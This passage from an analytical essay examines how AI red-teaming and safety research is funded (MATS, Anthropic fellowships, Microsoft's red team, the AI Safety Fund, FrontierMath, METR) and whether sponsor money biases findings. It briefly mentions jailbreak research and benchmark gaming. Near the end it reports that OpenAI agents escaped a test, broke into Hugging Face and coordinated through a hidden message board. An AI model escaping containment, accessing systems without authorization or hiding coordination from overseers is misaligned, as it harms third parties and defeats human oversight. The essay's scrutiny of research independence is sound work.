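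The two MATS payments come from Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, and may not apply to the latest cohort. MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, and now has about 100 mentors. Longterm Wiki credits the programme with over 160 research publications and more than 8,000 citations. It also reports that MATS invites selected fellows to continue for another 6 to 12 months. Economists would probably approve of this extension, because it might give fellows with promising ideas but no results yet time to finish, if MATS selects people for promise and not just for early papers.

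Anthropic began its fellowship with a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. The company now reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time. University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a listing for students, reports that over 80% of one earlier cohort produced papers. The two figures could both be right, since Anthropic may have quoted one of its better cohorts in the listing, and recent fellows may not have had time to publish.

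Anthropic's examples of published work include a way to block whole classes of jailbreak after seeing a handful of attacks, the discovery of subliminal learning, and AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain programs. All three count equally towards the 65%, but only the first is directly about jailbreaks. It is a defence, which can work without anyone knowing why the attacks do.

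The hiring figure mostly measures how well the programme recruits staff, rather than what fellows discover. Anthropic can watch each fellow work for four months before deciding whether to offer a job, and this is apparently a good way to recruit. Hiring may lead to more discoveries if former fellows use their new access to study attacks, but Anthropic doesn't report how many do.

These totals may also become harder to interpret. By September 2026 the programme had separate tracks for reinforcement learning and for the performance of machine-learning systems, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). If Anthropic later reports a single publication rate across all tracks, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the output concerns safety, or attacks in particular.

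OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is too new to have results. It runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and covers subjects including robustness, agent oversight and severe misuse. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, reports that fellows receive a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI expects papers, benchmarks or datasets in return. A new collection of jailbreaks could meet that expectation.

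### Mentors and computing power

At Anthropic's current rates, a fellow costs about $65,000 in stipend over four months and another $60,000 in computing. The total of about $125,000, excluding the mentor's time, is more than three times the top reward in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty. If 65% of fellows publish, the cost is roughly $190,000 per fellow who publishes. There are reasons to think that the computing and mentoring together matter more to the research than the stipend.

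In a MATS survey, 30% of the alumni who responded said they would have taken part without any stipend, and respondents singled out mentorship and their peers when rating the programme. Only 72 people responded, a rate of 46% according to MATS. About 22 of them said they would have come unpaid, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 14% to 68%, depending on how the rest would have answered.

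The survey also covered only people who became fellows. Someone with no savings might be unable to join without a stipend, and wouldn't be among the alumni if MATS had offered none. The stipend may therefore determine who can join, even if it adds little to fellows' research. That would matter for attack research, where people from unusual backgrounds sometimes notice things that specialists miss.

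Mentors can help most with choosing a question. At Anthropic, they propose projects, and each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor. A newcomer therefore gets a problem that an experienced researcher thinks is worth four months of work, which should prevent some of the near-identical jailbreak papers that academics complain about. This arrangement also makes credit harder to assign, because the idea behind a fellow's discovery may have come from a salaried employee, and the fellowship may mainly have supplied the labour to test it. The repeated-sampling attack had this kind of mixed origin.

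Special access to models probably explains less of the fellows' output than one might expect. According to the University of Chicago's listing, Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-weight models and the public interfaces that customers use. They also get money to run many experiments on these models. This may be enough. Ye and Cui needed only an open-weight model to measure role confusion, although studying many-shot jailbreaking required access to Anthropic's models during training.

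Some grants provide only computing power. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service to people doing safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Nobody seems to have compared recipients of such credits with similar people who also had a mentor, which would help show how much the credits and the mentoring each contribute.

### Red-teaming a hundred products

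*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, is an unusually full account of what a company's red team does. It draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's own staff and presents eight lessons and five case studies, but it doesn't tally what the team found.

The case studies cover very different problems. In one, the team found that a model's safeguards were weaker against text inside a picture than against typed text. In another, a video-processing product contained an outdated component with an ordinary software flaw. The team also looked at how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, a situation that can arise without an attacker. This range is useful to Microsoft, but it leaves the team less time for any one type of failure.

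One lesson is that testers often don't need sophisticated methods, because simple prompts and weaknesses in the surrounding software are enough. This is good advice for a team that protects products, since real attackers will also try the easy things first. It also suggests why such a team may not find many new mechanisms of failure. If a product launches in two weeks, the testers can run dozens of known attacks before then and will probably find something for the engineers to fix. A study of why one of those attacks works might take six months and make no difference to the launch.

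Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory applies to salaried staff too, because a manager who counts products tested or flaws found can bring back the incentive to prefer exploits. The Microsoft team had too many products to keep testing everything by hand, so it built a tool called PyRIT to automate some of the work. Automation makes known attacks easy to repeat and, at least in principle, frees people for harder problems. But they can work on those problems only if their managers don't fill the time with more products.

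Microsoft's red team distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking, which measures known risks on a fixed set of questions, and argues that new abilities can create harms that no benchmark yet covers. For each finding, the team describes the attacker's technique, the weakness it exploited and the resulting harm separately. If Microsoft published its findings in that form, outsiders could see how many different weaknesses the exploits came from.

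### What staff can do with more time

Developers publish their staff's work in both system cards and research papers. System cards, which accompany new models, mostly give results on particular tests, such as the share of cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI's Astra refuses. Research papers are more likely to contain a general finding, such as Anthropic's formula for many-shot jailbreaking. A developer may employ different people to produce each, and counting both as "staff red-teaming" hides the difference between employees who have to clear a product for release and those who can spend a year on one question.

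Government testers both test models before launch and do longer research. UK AISI reports having over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, but doesn't report how many of its staff study attacks. It tested GPT-5.6 under a deadline before launch, but its staff also spent months on their automated attack on classifiers. This is only one case, but it suggests that a team with launch deadlines can still make discoveries if its employer sets aside time for research.

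A permanent team can build on its own earlier work. It can keep a collection of old attacks, try them on each new model and notice which ones recur. Deep access also lets it compare versions of a model or safeguard that outsiders never see. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, drew on earlier attacks when they redesigned Anthropic's classifiers. A four-month fellow would rarely have time to build such a collection, and a bounty hunter usually sees only their own attempts.

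It is harder to show how often staff use these advantages. Employers generally don't publish how long their red-teamers stay, how much of their time goes to launches, or how many long projects they abandon. We know that UK AISI spent months on a successful method, but not whether it or a developer also spent months on ideas that failed. We therefore can't tell whether a company gets one mechanism for every three long projects or for every fifty.

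### Good applicants and good programmes

Fellowships select their members carefully, which makes their results hard to interpret. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and roughly one in 18 got an offer, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of several years of applications. Many of those selected would presumably have done good research anyway. If 65% of a fellowship's members publish, but 50% of them would have published without it, the programme has raised the rate by 15 percentage points. The publication rate alone will make any programme with strong applicants look effective.

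Grant funds have the same problem. UK AISI funded 60 of more than 800 proposals, chosen partly for each team's track record. Some of those teams would have found other money for the same research.

Information from MATS applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did once there. This is partly a statistical effect, because only people who had passed selection were rated, and differences among strong applicants are harder to measure than differences among all applicants. Still, if selectors can't reliably tell which strong applicants will do best, those who narrowly missed a place should be similar enough to those who narrowly got one to make a good comparison group. The roughly 63 people MATS put on its waiting list for summer 2026 could form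 such a group.

Mentors' ratings wouldn't be a good way to compare the groups, even if both had mentors. In the MATS data, a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in the ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow's work seems to rate it highly on everything, so the scores probably can't be used to tell a deep explanation from an impressive exploit.

Alumni surveys have a different bias. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, from the same set of analyses, uses a 2025 survey of 123 alumni and warns that respondents were mostly engaged or successful. It treats their opinions about what MATS did for them as subjective, not as an estimate of the program's effect. That caution seems right and also applies to the earlier survey about stipends.

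Counting papers avoids relying on self-assessment, but it leaves out what funders of attack research most need to know. If four fellows write one paper, all four count as published. A paper may report another jailbreak in a known class, while a fellow who shows that a popular explanation is wrong may struggle to publish the result. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a record of 584 entries from five MATS cohorts, with each fellow's paper and citation counts. Someone could use a record like this to find the papers on attacks and apply the three tests to them. Citation counts alone aren't enough, because a memorable jailbreak can attract many citations.

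### A fairer evaluation

A fair evaluation would begin before the programme awarded any money, with a record of who applied, what each person proposed to study and what they expected to do if rejected. The programme would give places to the clearly strongest applicants as usual, then hold a lottery among those near the cut-off. Evaluators would follow the lottery winners and losers for two or three years and ask whether the losers had found another fellowship, since many would.

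The programme would also keep a record of each project, including abandoned ones. The record should cover salaries, computing power, mentors' hours, what access the researcher had and who suggested the question. If it didn't show who suggested the question, a fellowship could take credit for ideas that came from its mentors, or a company for ideas that came from its fellows.

Judges who didn't know the source of the money would then assess the results. They could judge the explanation soon but would have to wait a year or more to test prediction and survival. Staff teams can't easily hire by lottery, but a developer could assign some red-teamers at random to six months without launch duties and have their work judged in the same way.

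The main difficulty is that researchers rarely find new mechanisms. Evaluators would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the publication rate from 50% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. If 1% of researchers find a new mechanism without a fellowship and 2% find one with it, detecting that doubling by the same standard would take about 2,300 people in each group. The fellows alone would fill roughly nineteen MATS cohorts.

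No single programme can wait for that, so evaluators would have to score partial progress, such as a tested cause that explains only some attacks, or convincing evidence that an accepted explanation is wrong. Programmes could also pool their records, but they would have to agree on what counts as an explanation and publish the projects that produced none.

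## Whether a sponsor's money changes what research finds

Developers pay for much of the research on how their own models fail, and their money could bias it in two ways. It could bias the results, so that funded researchers reach more favourable answers than independent researchers who study the same question. It could also bias the agenda by drawing researchers towards some questions and away from others. A biased agenda can mislead people even if every study is accurate. Most of the evidence about biased results comes from medicine, while the evidence from AI is mainly about the agenda.

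### Drug trials with and without a sponsor

The best-known measurements come from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical-device research by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. They collected 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

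The reviewers expressed each difference as a risk ratio, which here is the share of sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
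| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to show a difference.

Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well the two groups of studies randomised patients, concealed the assignments or kept track of people afterwards. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A reviewer checking for these standard faults would therefore have rated the sponsored studies at least as highly as the others.

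A more innocent explanation is that companies mostly pay to test drugs they already have good reason to believe in. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, controlled for this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial, according to Drug Discovery News. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding, as ScienceBlog reports. Three trials prove little on their own, but Oostrom's initial analysis covered 509 trials.

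The trials' observable features didn't explain the difference. Publication bias, in which unwelcome results go unpublished, was important. Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help.

### A tobacco fund that chose projects in two ways

In 1988 three American tobacco companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research. Scientists reviewed some of its projects before the centre funded them, while tobacco executives awarded money to other projects directly. Barnes and Bero compared the two kinds in *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996). The projects the executives chose were more likely to be about secondhand smoke and to support the industry's position. The industry was also more likely to use them to argue against restrictions on smoking in public places.

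The same companies paid for both kinds, so the source of the money can't explain the difference. The two kinds differed in who chose the projects. The executives may have picked researchers who already agreed with them, so nobody would have had to change a result to please the sponsor.

Peer review didn't make the centre harmless, though. Barnes and Bero suggest that the companies may have funded the peer-reviewed projects to gain credibility and to direct attention to other indoor pollutants. This fits the founders' stated aim to "expand interest beyond the misplaced emphasis solely on environmental tobacco smoke", quoted in TobaccoTactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)*. Similarly, a developer that lets independent scientists award its grants would give up some influence over results, but would keep its influence over the agenda if it still set the topic.

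### How money can act without fraud

A sponsor can get a favourable answer by choosing the question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with a different dose of itself, or with another drug from the same company. Such a trial can be honest, but it can't show that a competitor's drug is better. Similarly, testing a defence only against last year's jailbreaks can't show that it fails against newer ones.

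Researchers also choose how strong the evidence must be. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, give an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Its researchers used a lenient standard (p < 0.1) in a study of benefits to well-being. In a study with outside academics, people who left Facebook before the 2020 American election were less likely to vote for Trump. That result had a p-value of 0.015, but it was no longer significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Applying the strict standard to harms and the lenient one to benefits is a problem, even though the correction is good practice and either standard might be defensible alone.

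Companies can also control who gets data. Academics in one of Meta's data-sharing programmes waited almost two years for access. After writing several papers, they learned that the data lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate, but outsiders had no other source to check the data against. Researchers who need a developer's unreleased models or safeguards are similarly dependent on the developer, and might hesitate to publish something that could lose them access.

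A company may keep an unwelcome finding to itself, or release it late. In the late 1970s Exxon produced accurate projections of global warming and didn't disclose them. Non-disclosure agreements make it easier for technology companies to withhold or delay findings.

A paper's wording can favour its sponsor even when its results don't. In the Cochrane review, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares technology companies with tobacco companies, cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

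A researcher's hope of another grant or a job is harder to detect, because the sponsor doesn't have to ask for anything. *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of alcohol-industry funding early in researchers' careers, notes that there is little research on how people decide whether to seek such money. The question matters for fellowships at AI developers, because a fellow's sponsor may also be their most likely next employer.

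A sponsor can also shift a whole field by funding some honest researchers and not others, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial selection. Suppose twenty laboratories study whether a defence works. Ten test it against a fixed list of attacks and usually find that it does, while the other ten let the attacker adapt and usually find that it doesn't. If a developer funds only the first ten, and the money lets each of them publish three papers for every one from an unfunded laboratory, the field will produce about thirty reassuring papers for every ten worrying ones, even though no researcher has changed their mind or misreported anything.

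### What researchers have measured in AI

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. For 149 of them, public information showed whether they had received grants or awards from large technology companies, and 77 (52%) had. Because the other 118 are unknown, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%.

According to the paper, of the 33 people who had published on the ethics of AI and whose history was known, 32 had some financial tie to a large technology company. This counts any tie at any stage of a career, including an internship or a doctoral scholarship. 58% had received direct grants or awards from such a company, the same share as among AI researchers in general, so these figures give no sign that companies were singling out their critics for grants.

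Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 position papers in *Nature* and *Science* on AI's effects on society had at least one author with such a tie. They did not measure whether authors with ties reached different conclusions. They say they can't show an intention to influence academics, but argue that money can influence them without it.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the topics of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to what happens once people are using them. After adjusting for shared authorship, the universities produced 53 papers on misinformation and the companies 8, although the universities published only about 2.3 times as many papers on generative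 AI overall. But high-risk uses and harms of this kind made up a small share of both groups' work, at 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'.

Academic priorities may partly follow those of AI companies. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found that academics and developers emphasised similar risks. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, ten were about AI's effects on thinking and mental health. They list industry's capture of academic research as one of five possible reasons, alongside regulation and the appeal of problems on which progress is easy, but didn't test which was right.

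Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that AI safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Part of that gap exists because Silva counted research on discrimination and privacy as ethics, and research on misuse as safety. A critic could still say that a focus on misuse suits developers, because people mostly blame the attacker, not the product, for a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

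Social media research provides a precedent. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had industry ties recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules, most of them undisclosed. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the money had changed researchers' interests or gone to people who already had those interests.

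The form of support may also matter. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI models and found that company cloud credits were associated with less use of open-weight models. This doesn't show that the credits caused the difference, and probably few of the papers were about attacks. If credits did reduce the use of open-weight models in attack research, researchers would work less with models whose internals they can inspect, and so would run fewer experiments like the one Ye and Cui used to explain fake reasoning.

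These studies of AI are evidence of a biased research agenda, but not strong evidence that money caused the bias. None of them compares the findings of developer-funded and independent safety research, and none separates work on mechanisms from work on single exploits. There should be enough papers to attempt both comparisons. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that more than a third of the 2024 papers in language processing, the field that produced chatbots, had an industry-affiliated author.

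### Why a developer may want bad news

A drug company that pays for a late-stage trial hopes the drug will work, and it may lose the whole market if the result is bad. A developer that pays for attacks on its model before release has nearly the opposite incentive. If its testers miss a universal jailbreak, a criminal may find it after launch, so the developer would much rather pay $35,000 to learn about it privately.

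Bounty hunters also want to find flaws, since they earn nothing for reporting that a model is safe. Exploits are easy to check, so neither side gains much from flattering language. The closest parallel in medicine is probably a company's screening for toxic effects before it spends heavily on trials.

There is some published evidence that a sponsor's money need not prevent unfavourable findings. Anthropic helped pay for the repeated-sampling research, which broke one of Anthropic's own models. Staff from three developers helped Nasr and colleagues break twelve published defences. The designers of those defences had reported overoptimistic results, which suggests that wanting one's own invention to work can be as much of a problem as a sponsor's money.

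### Findings that a developer can't patch

The argument is much weaker when research finds a harm that the sponsor cannot fix and stay profitable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) distinguish such harms from problems that a company can afford to fix. Asbestos companies and Exxon kept quiet about harms of the first kind.

An unsolved failure class could easily become a problem of that kind. Suppose a researcher showed that attackers will always be able to hijack any agent that reads web pages. The developer couldn't patch this and might have to restrict or withdraw a profitable product, so it would have good reason to prefer a hundred separate exploits to that one conclusion. Without suppressing anything, it could pay promptly for every exploit, truthfully announce how many it had fixed, and never fund anyone to study whether the whole approach was unsafe.

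Existing bounty terms look a lot like this, but they don't prove the motive. OpenAI says it excludes jailbreaks because nobody can fix them one at a time, and an engineer with no interest in public relations might give the same reason.

Developers have published some unfavorable general findings. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic reported that ordinary safety training doesn't cure many-shot jailbreaking, though they also offered a partial remedy. A finding with no remedy would be harder to publish, and if a developer had buried one, outsiders probably wouldn't know. Historians understand the tobacco industry's methods largely because millions of pages of its internal documents became public, as *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* points out. Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable documents from technology companies.

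A developer's interests can also change after a test. Before launch, it wants attackers to succeed so that it can fix what they find. Once it cites the same test as evidence of safety, it benefits if they failed. Its choice of model version, questions and passing mark then begins to resemble a drug company's choice of what to compare its drug with. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, for example, entrants attacked a prototype that could not have been sold because it refused too many ordinary requests. Anthropic published the refusal rate, so readers could take it into account.

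Comparisons between companies need the same care. Lundh said of an earlier version of the Cochrane review that when a sponsored study compared two drugs directly, the sponsor's drug usually did better (UCSF (2012)). Anthropic's models likewise did best in the Gray Swan contest that Anthropic had proposed. Hiding the models' names from entrants was a sensible precaution, but sponsored drug trials still favoured their sponsors even though they were better blinded than other trials. The contest result is probably sound, since a later Claude model was also hard to break on FAR.AI's separate leaderboard.

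So a developer's money seems unlikely to make testers overlook exploits. It is more likely to affect which general questions they ask and which answers reach the public. Someone could test this with a comparison like Oostrom's, recording how often developer-funded and independent papers on the same failure class conclude that a defence will hold. Later attacks would show which group's conclusions were too optimistic.

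## How developers fund their critics, and the safeguards on offer

A developer's influence over the critics it pays depends on the terms of each arrangement, especially who picks the projects, who owns the results and who can cut off access. The best-documented arrangements mostly fund tests of what models can do, not studies of jailbreaks, but people who attack models depend on developers in the same ways.

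### The AI Safety Fund changes hands

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped create the AI Safety Fund to pay outside researchers. The four companies had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, a few months earlier. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the fund's size as $12 million but doesn't break it down by donor.

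At first the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a first round in which the fund invited particular researchers instead of holding an open competition, and paid only for work on models already in use. Twelve recipients shared $4 million. One, SecureBio, wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can help with practical problems in a virus laboratory. Another, Nemesys Insights, wrote about a thousand prompts on bacterial weapons. The questions and prompts help developers measure how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards, but don't help them learn why the safeguards fail.

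The fund asked for a second set of proposals in late 2024. In June 2025 Meridian, the outside administrator, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum's six board members are executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies whose models the grantees study. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals.

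The second round of grants doesn't seem to have avoided critical research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists recipients including FAR.AI, for a project on the gap between a model's safety and an adversary's abilities, and Faculty AI, for automated red-teaming on biological risks. But the Forum doesn't name the reviewers or list the ninety or so rejected proposals, so outsiders can't check whether it turned down the ones that were more awkward for developers.

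Meridian's closure was the immediate cause of this, so it could have happened without any developer planning it. The founders could have prevented it by naming a second independent administrator in advance. At most about $3 million remains, and the Forum intends to spend it on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks. A project to find out why a whole class of attacks works might not qualify.

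### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created to test models. Leading models solved less than 2% of them until December 2024, when OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. One of Epoch's contractors then complained that nobody had told the contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's support (Fortune, 2025).

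The contractor made the complaint in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who was paying and how much of the data OpenAI could see. Besiroglu called the secrecy a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that many of them never heard this.

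OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing to hold back. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Several people replied that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. Its engineers can run each experimental version of a model on the problems and keep whatever changes raise the score. The final model was never trained on the answers, but its score still overstates how well it would do on new problems.

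There is no evidence here that OpenAI did this. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. The 50 reserved problems would only partly settle the matter. A score of 25% on them has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so the test could expose a score that should have been 2%, but probably not one that should have been 18%.

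A developer could gain the same advantage by commissioning a collection of jailbreaks. If it owned the collection, it could adjust its safeguard classifiers until they blocked everything in it, then cite an outside organisation's test as evidence of safety.

Epoch still accepts money from AI companies. It has promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. One commenter suggested also asking an organisation whether it has any undisclosed funders and letting it answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". A confidentiality clause could still hide a sponsor's name, but the sponsor's existence would be harder to hide.

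### METR takes access but not money

METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR lists foundations, individuals, pooled philanthropic funds and UK AISI among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

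METR has tightened its rule on personal donations. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Barnes, said it was open to gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a leading AI company.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes as significant. It uses the models for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew free access would add to METR's costs. Barnes mentioned this access as one reason METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

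Access to unreleased models and internal records is worth more than the free use, because METR can't buy it elsewhere. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test their public products as a customer, but only after launch and without seeing how the company had trained or monitored them.

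Companies also review some of METR's work before publication. Sato, a member of METR's staff, said that the public version of its GPT-5 evaluation left out longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances and some background to an interim report. Sato said that the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable because METR hadn't intended the report as formal oversight. Readers can't check for themselves whether the cuts affected the conclusions or tone, though METR did tell them that it had made cuts.

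### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later Anthropic began giving six METR employees access much like that of its own staff.

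Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, and how much METR can tell the public will depend on what counts as sensitive and whether METR may say that it disagreed with a redaction.

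*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

Similar doubts apply to the wider group of organisations that test models. Twelve of them belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which has called on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the same people and funders recur across many members. The head of Guidelight, one of the members, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also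 support METR.

Gyges is right about where the power lies, but evaluators with these ties have still published unwelcome findings. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, whose researchers spent six days on its premises. They reported that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. However, the break-in would have been hard to keep quiet because the victim was another company. We know less about what evaluators would do with a finding that only they and the developer knew about.

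### Philanthropists with ties to a developer

An organisation that refuses developers' money usually depends on philanthropy, and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has a personal connection to Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and now works at the company. Fortune (2025) reported that he had also been a roommate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

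Coefficient pays for a good deal of outside scrutiny. It gave Redwood more than $36 million in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI asked Redwood to investigate its agents. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects this view of the organisation. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He also said that Redwood and similar organisations clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

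Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who recommend grants to list family members, partners, close friends, mentors, former employers and financial interests that might create a conflict. Lawyers can then require an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. This is a sensible way to stop someone from funding a friend. It is less suited to the subtler problem of a grant that helps or harms a company where the grantmaker has friends, although the policy is broad enough to cover that too. Coefficient keeps the disclosures internal, so outsiders can't judge how well the system works.

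Anthropic's wealth may soon matter more than these friendships. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that the founders' pledges were worth almost $38 billion in early 2026. Coefficient expects to give away about $2 billion this year across all causes and invites large donors to contribute to its funds. Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might review the company.

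METR refuses donations from AI companies' employees. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on such donations when Transformer looked in March 2026.

Even a donor who never interferes can create a dependency. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if donations come from AI shares, the money for scrutiny will fall when those shares do. An organisation whose budget rises and falls with Anthropic's valuation has a reason to want Anthropic to do well, whatever its conflict-of-interest policy. A donor's ties are also evidence of a possible bias in which questions get funded, since people who share friends and a view of the main dangers tend to fund similar questions. None of this shows that those ties changed a finding.

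### Which safeguard stops what

Money can influence research by several routes, and each common safeguard blocks only one or two of them.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | One sponsor's threat to stop paying | Interests that all the sponsors share | AI Safety Fund |
| Outside selection of projects | Choosing friendly researchers | The sponsor's choice of topic | AI Safety Fund until 2025 |
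| Multi-year money | Fear of losing the next payment | The same fear near the end of the term | HHMI's appointments in biology |
| Guaranteed publication | Burying a result | Redactions, and questions nobody studied | METR's work at Anthropic |
| Disclosure rules | Secret sponsorship | Influence by known sponsors | Epoch AI's promises since FrontierMath |
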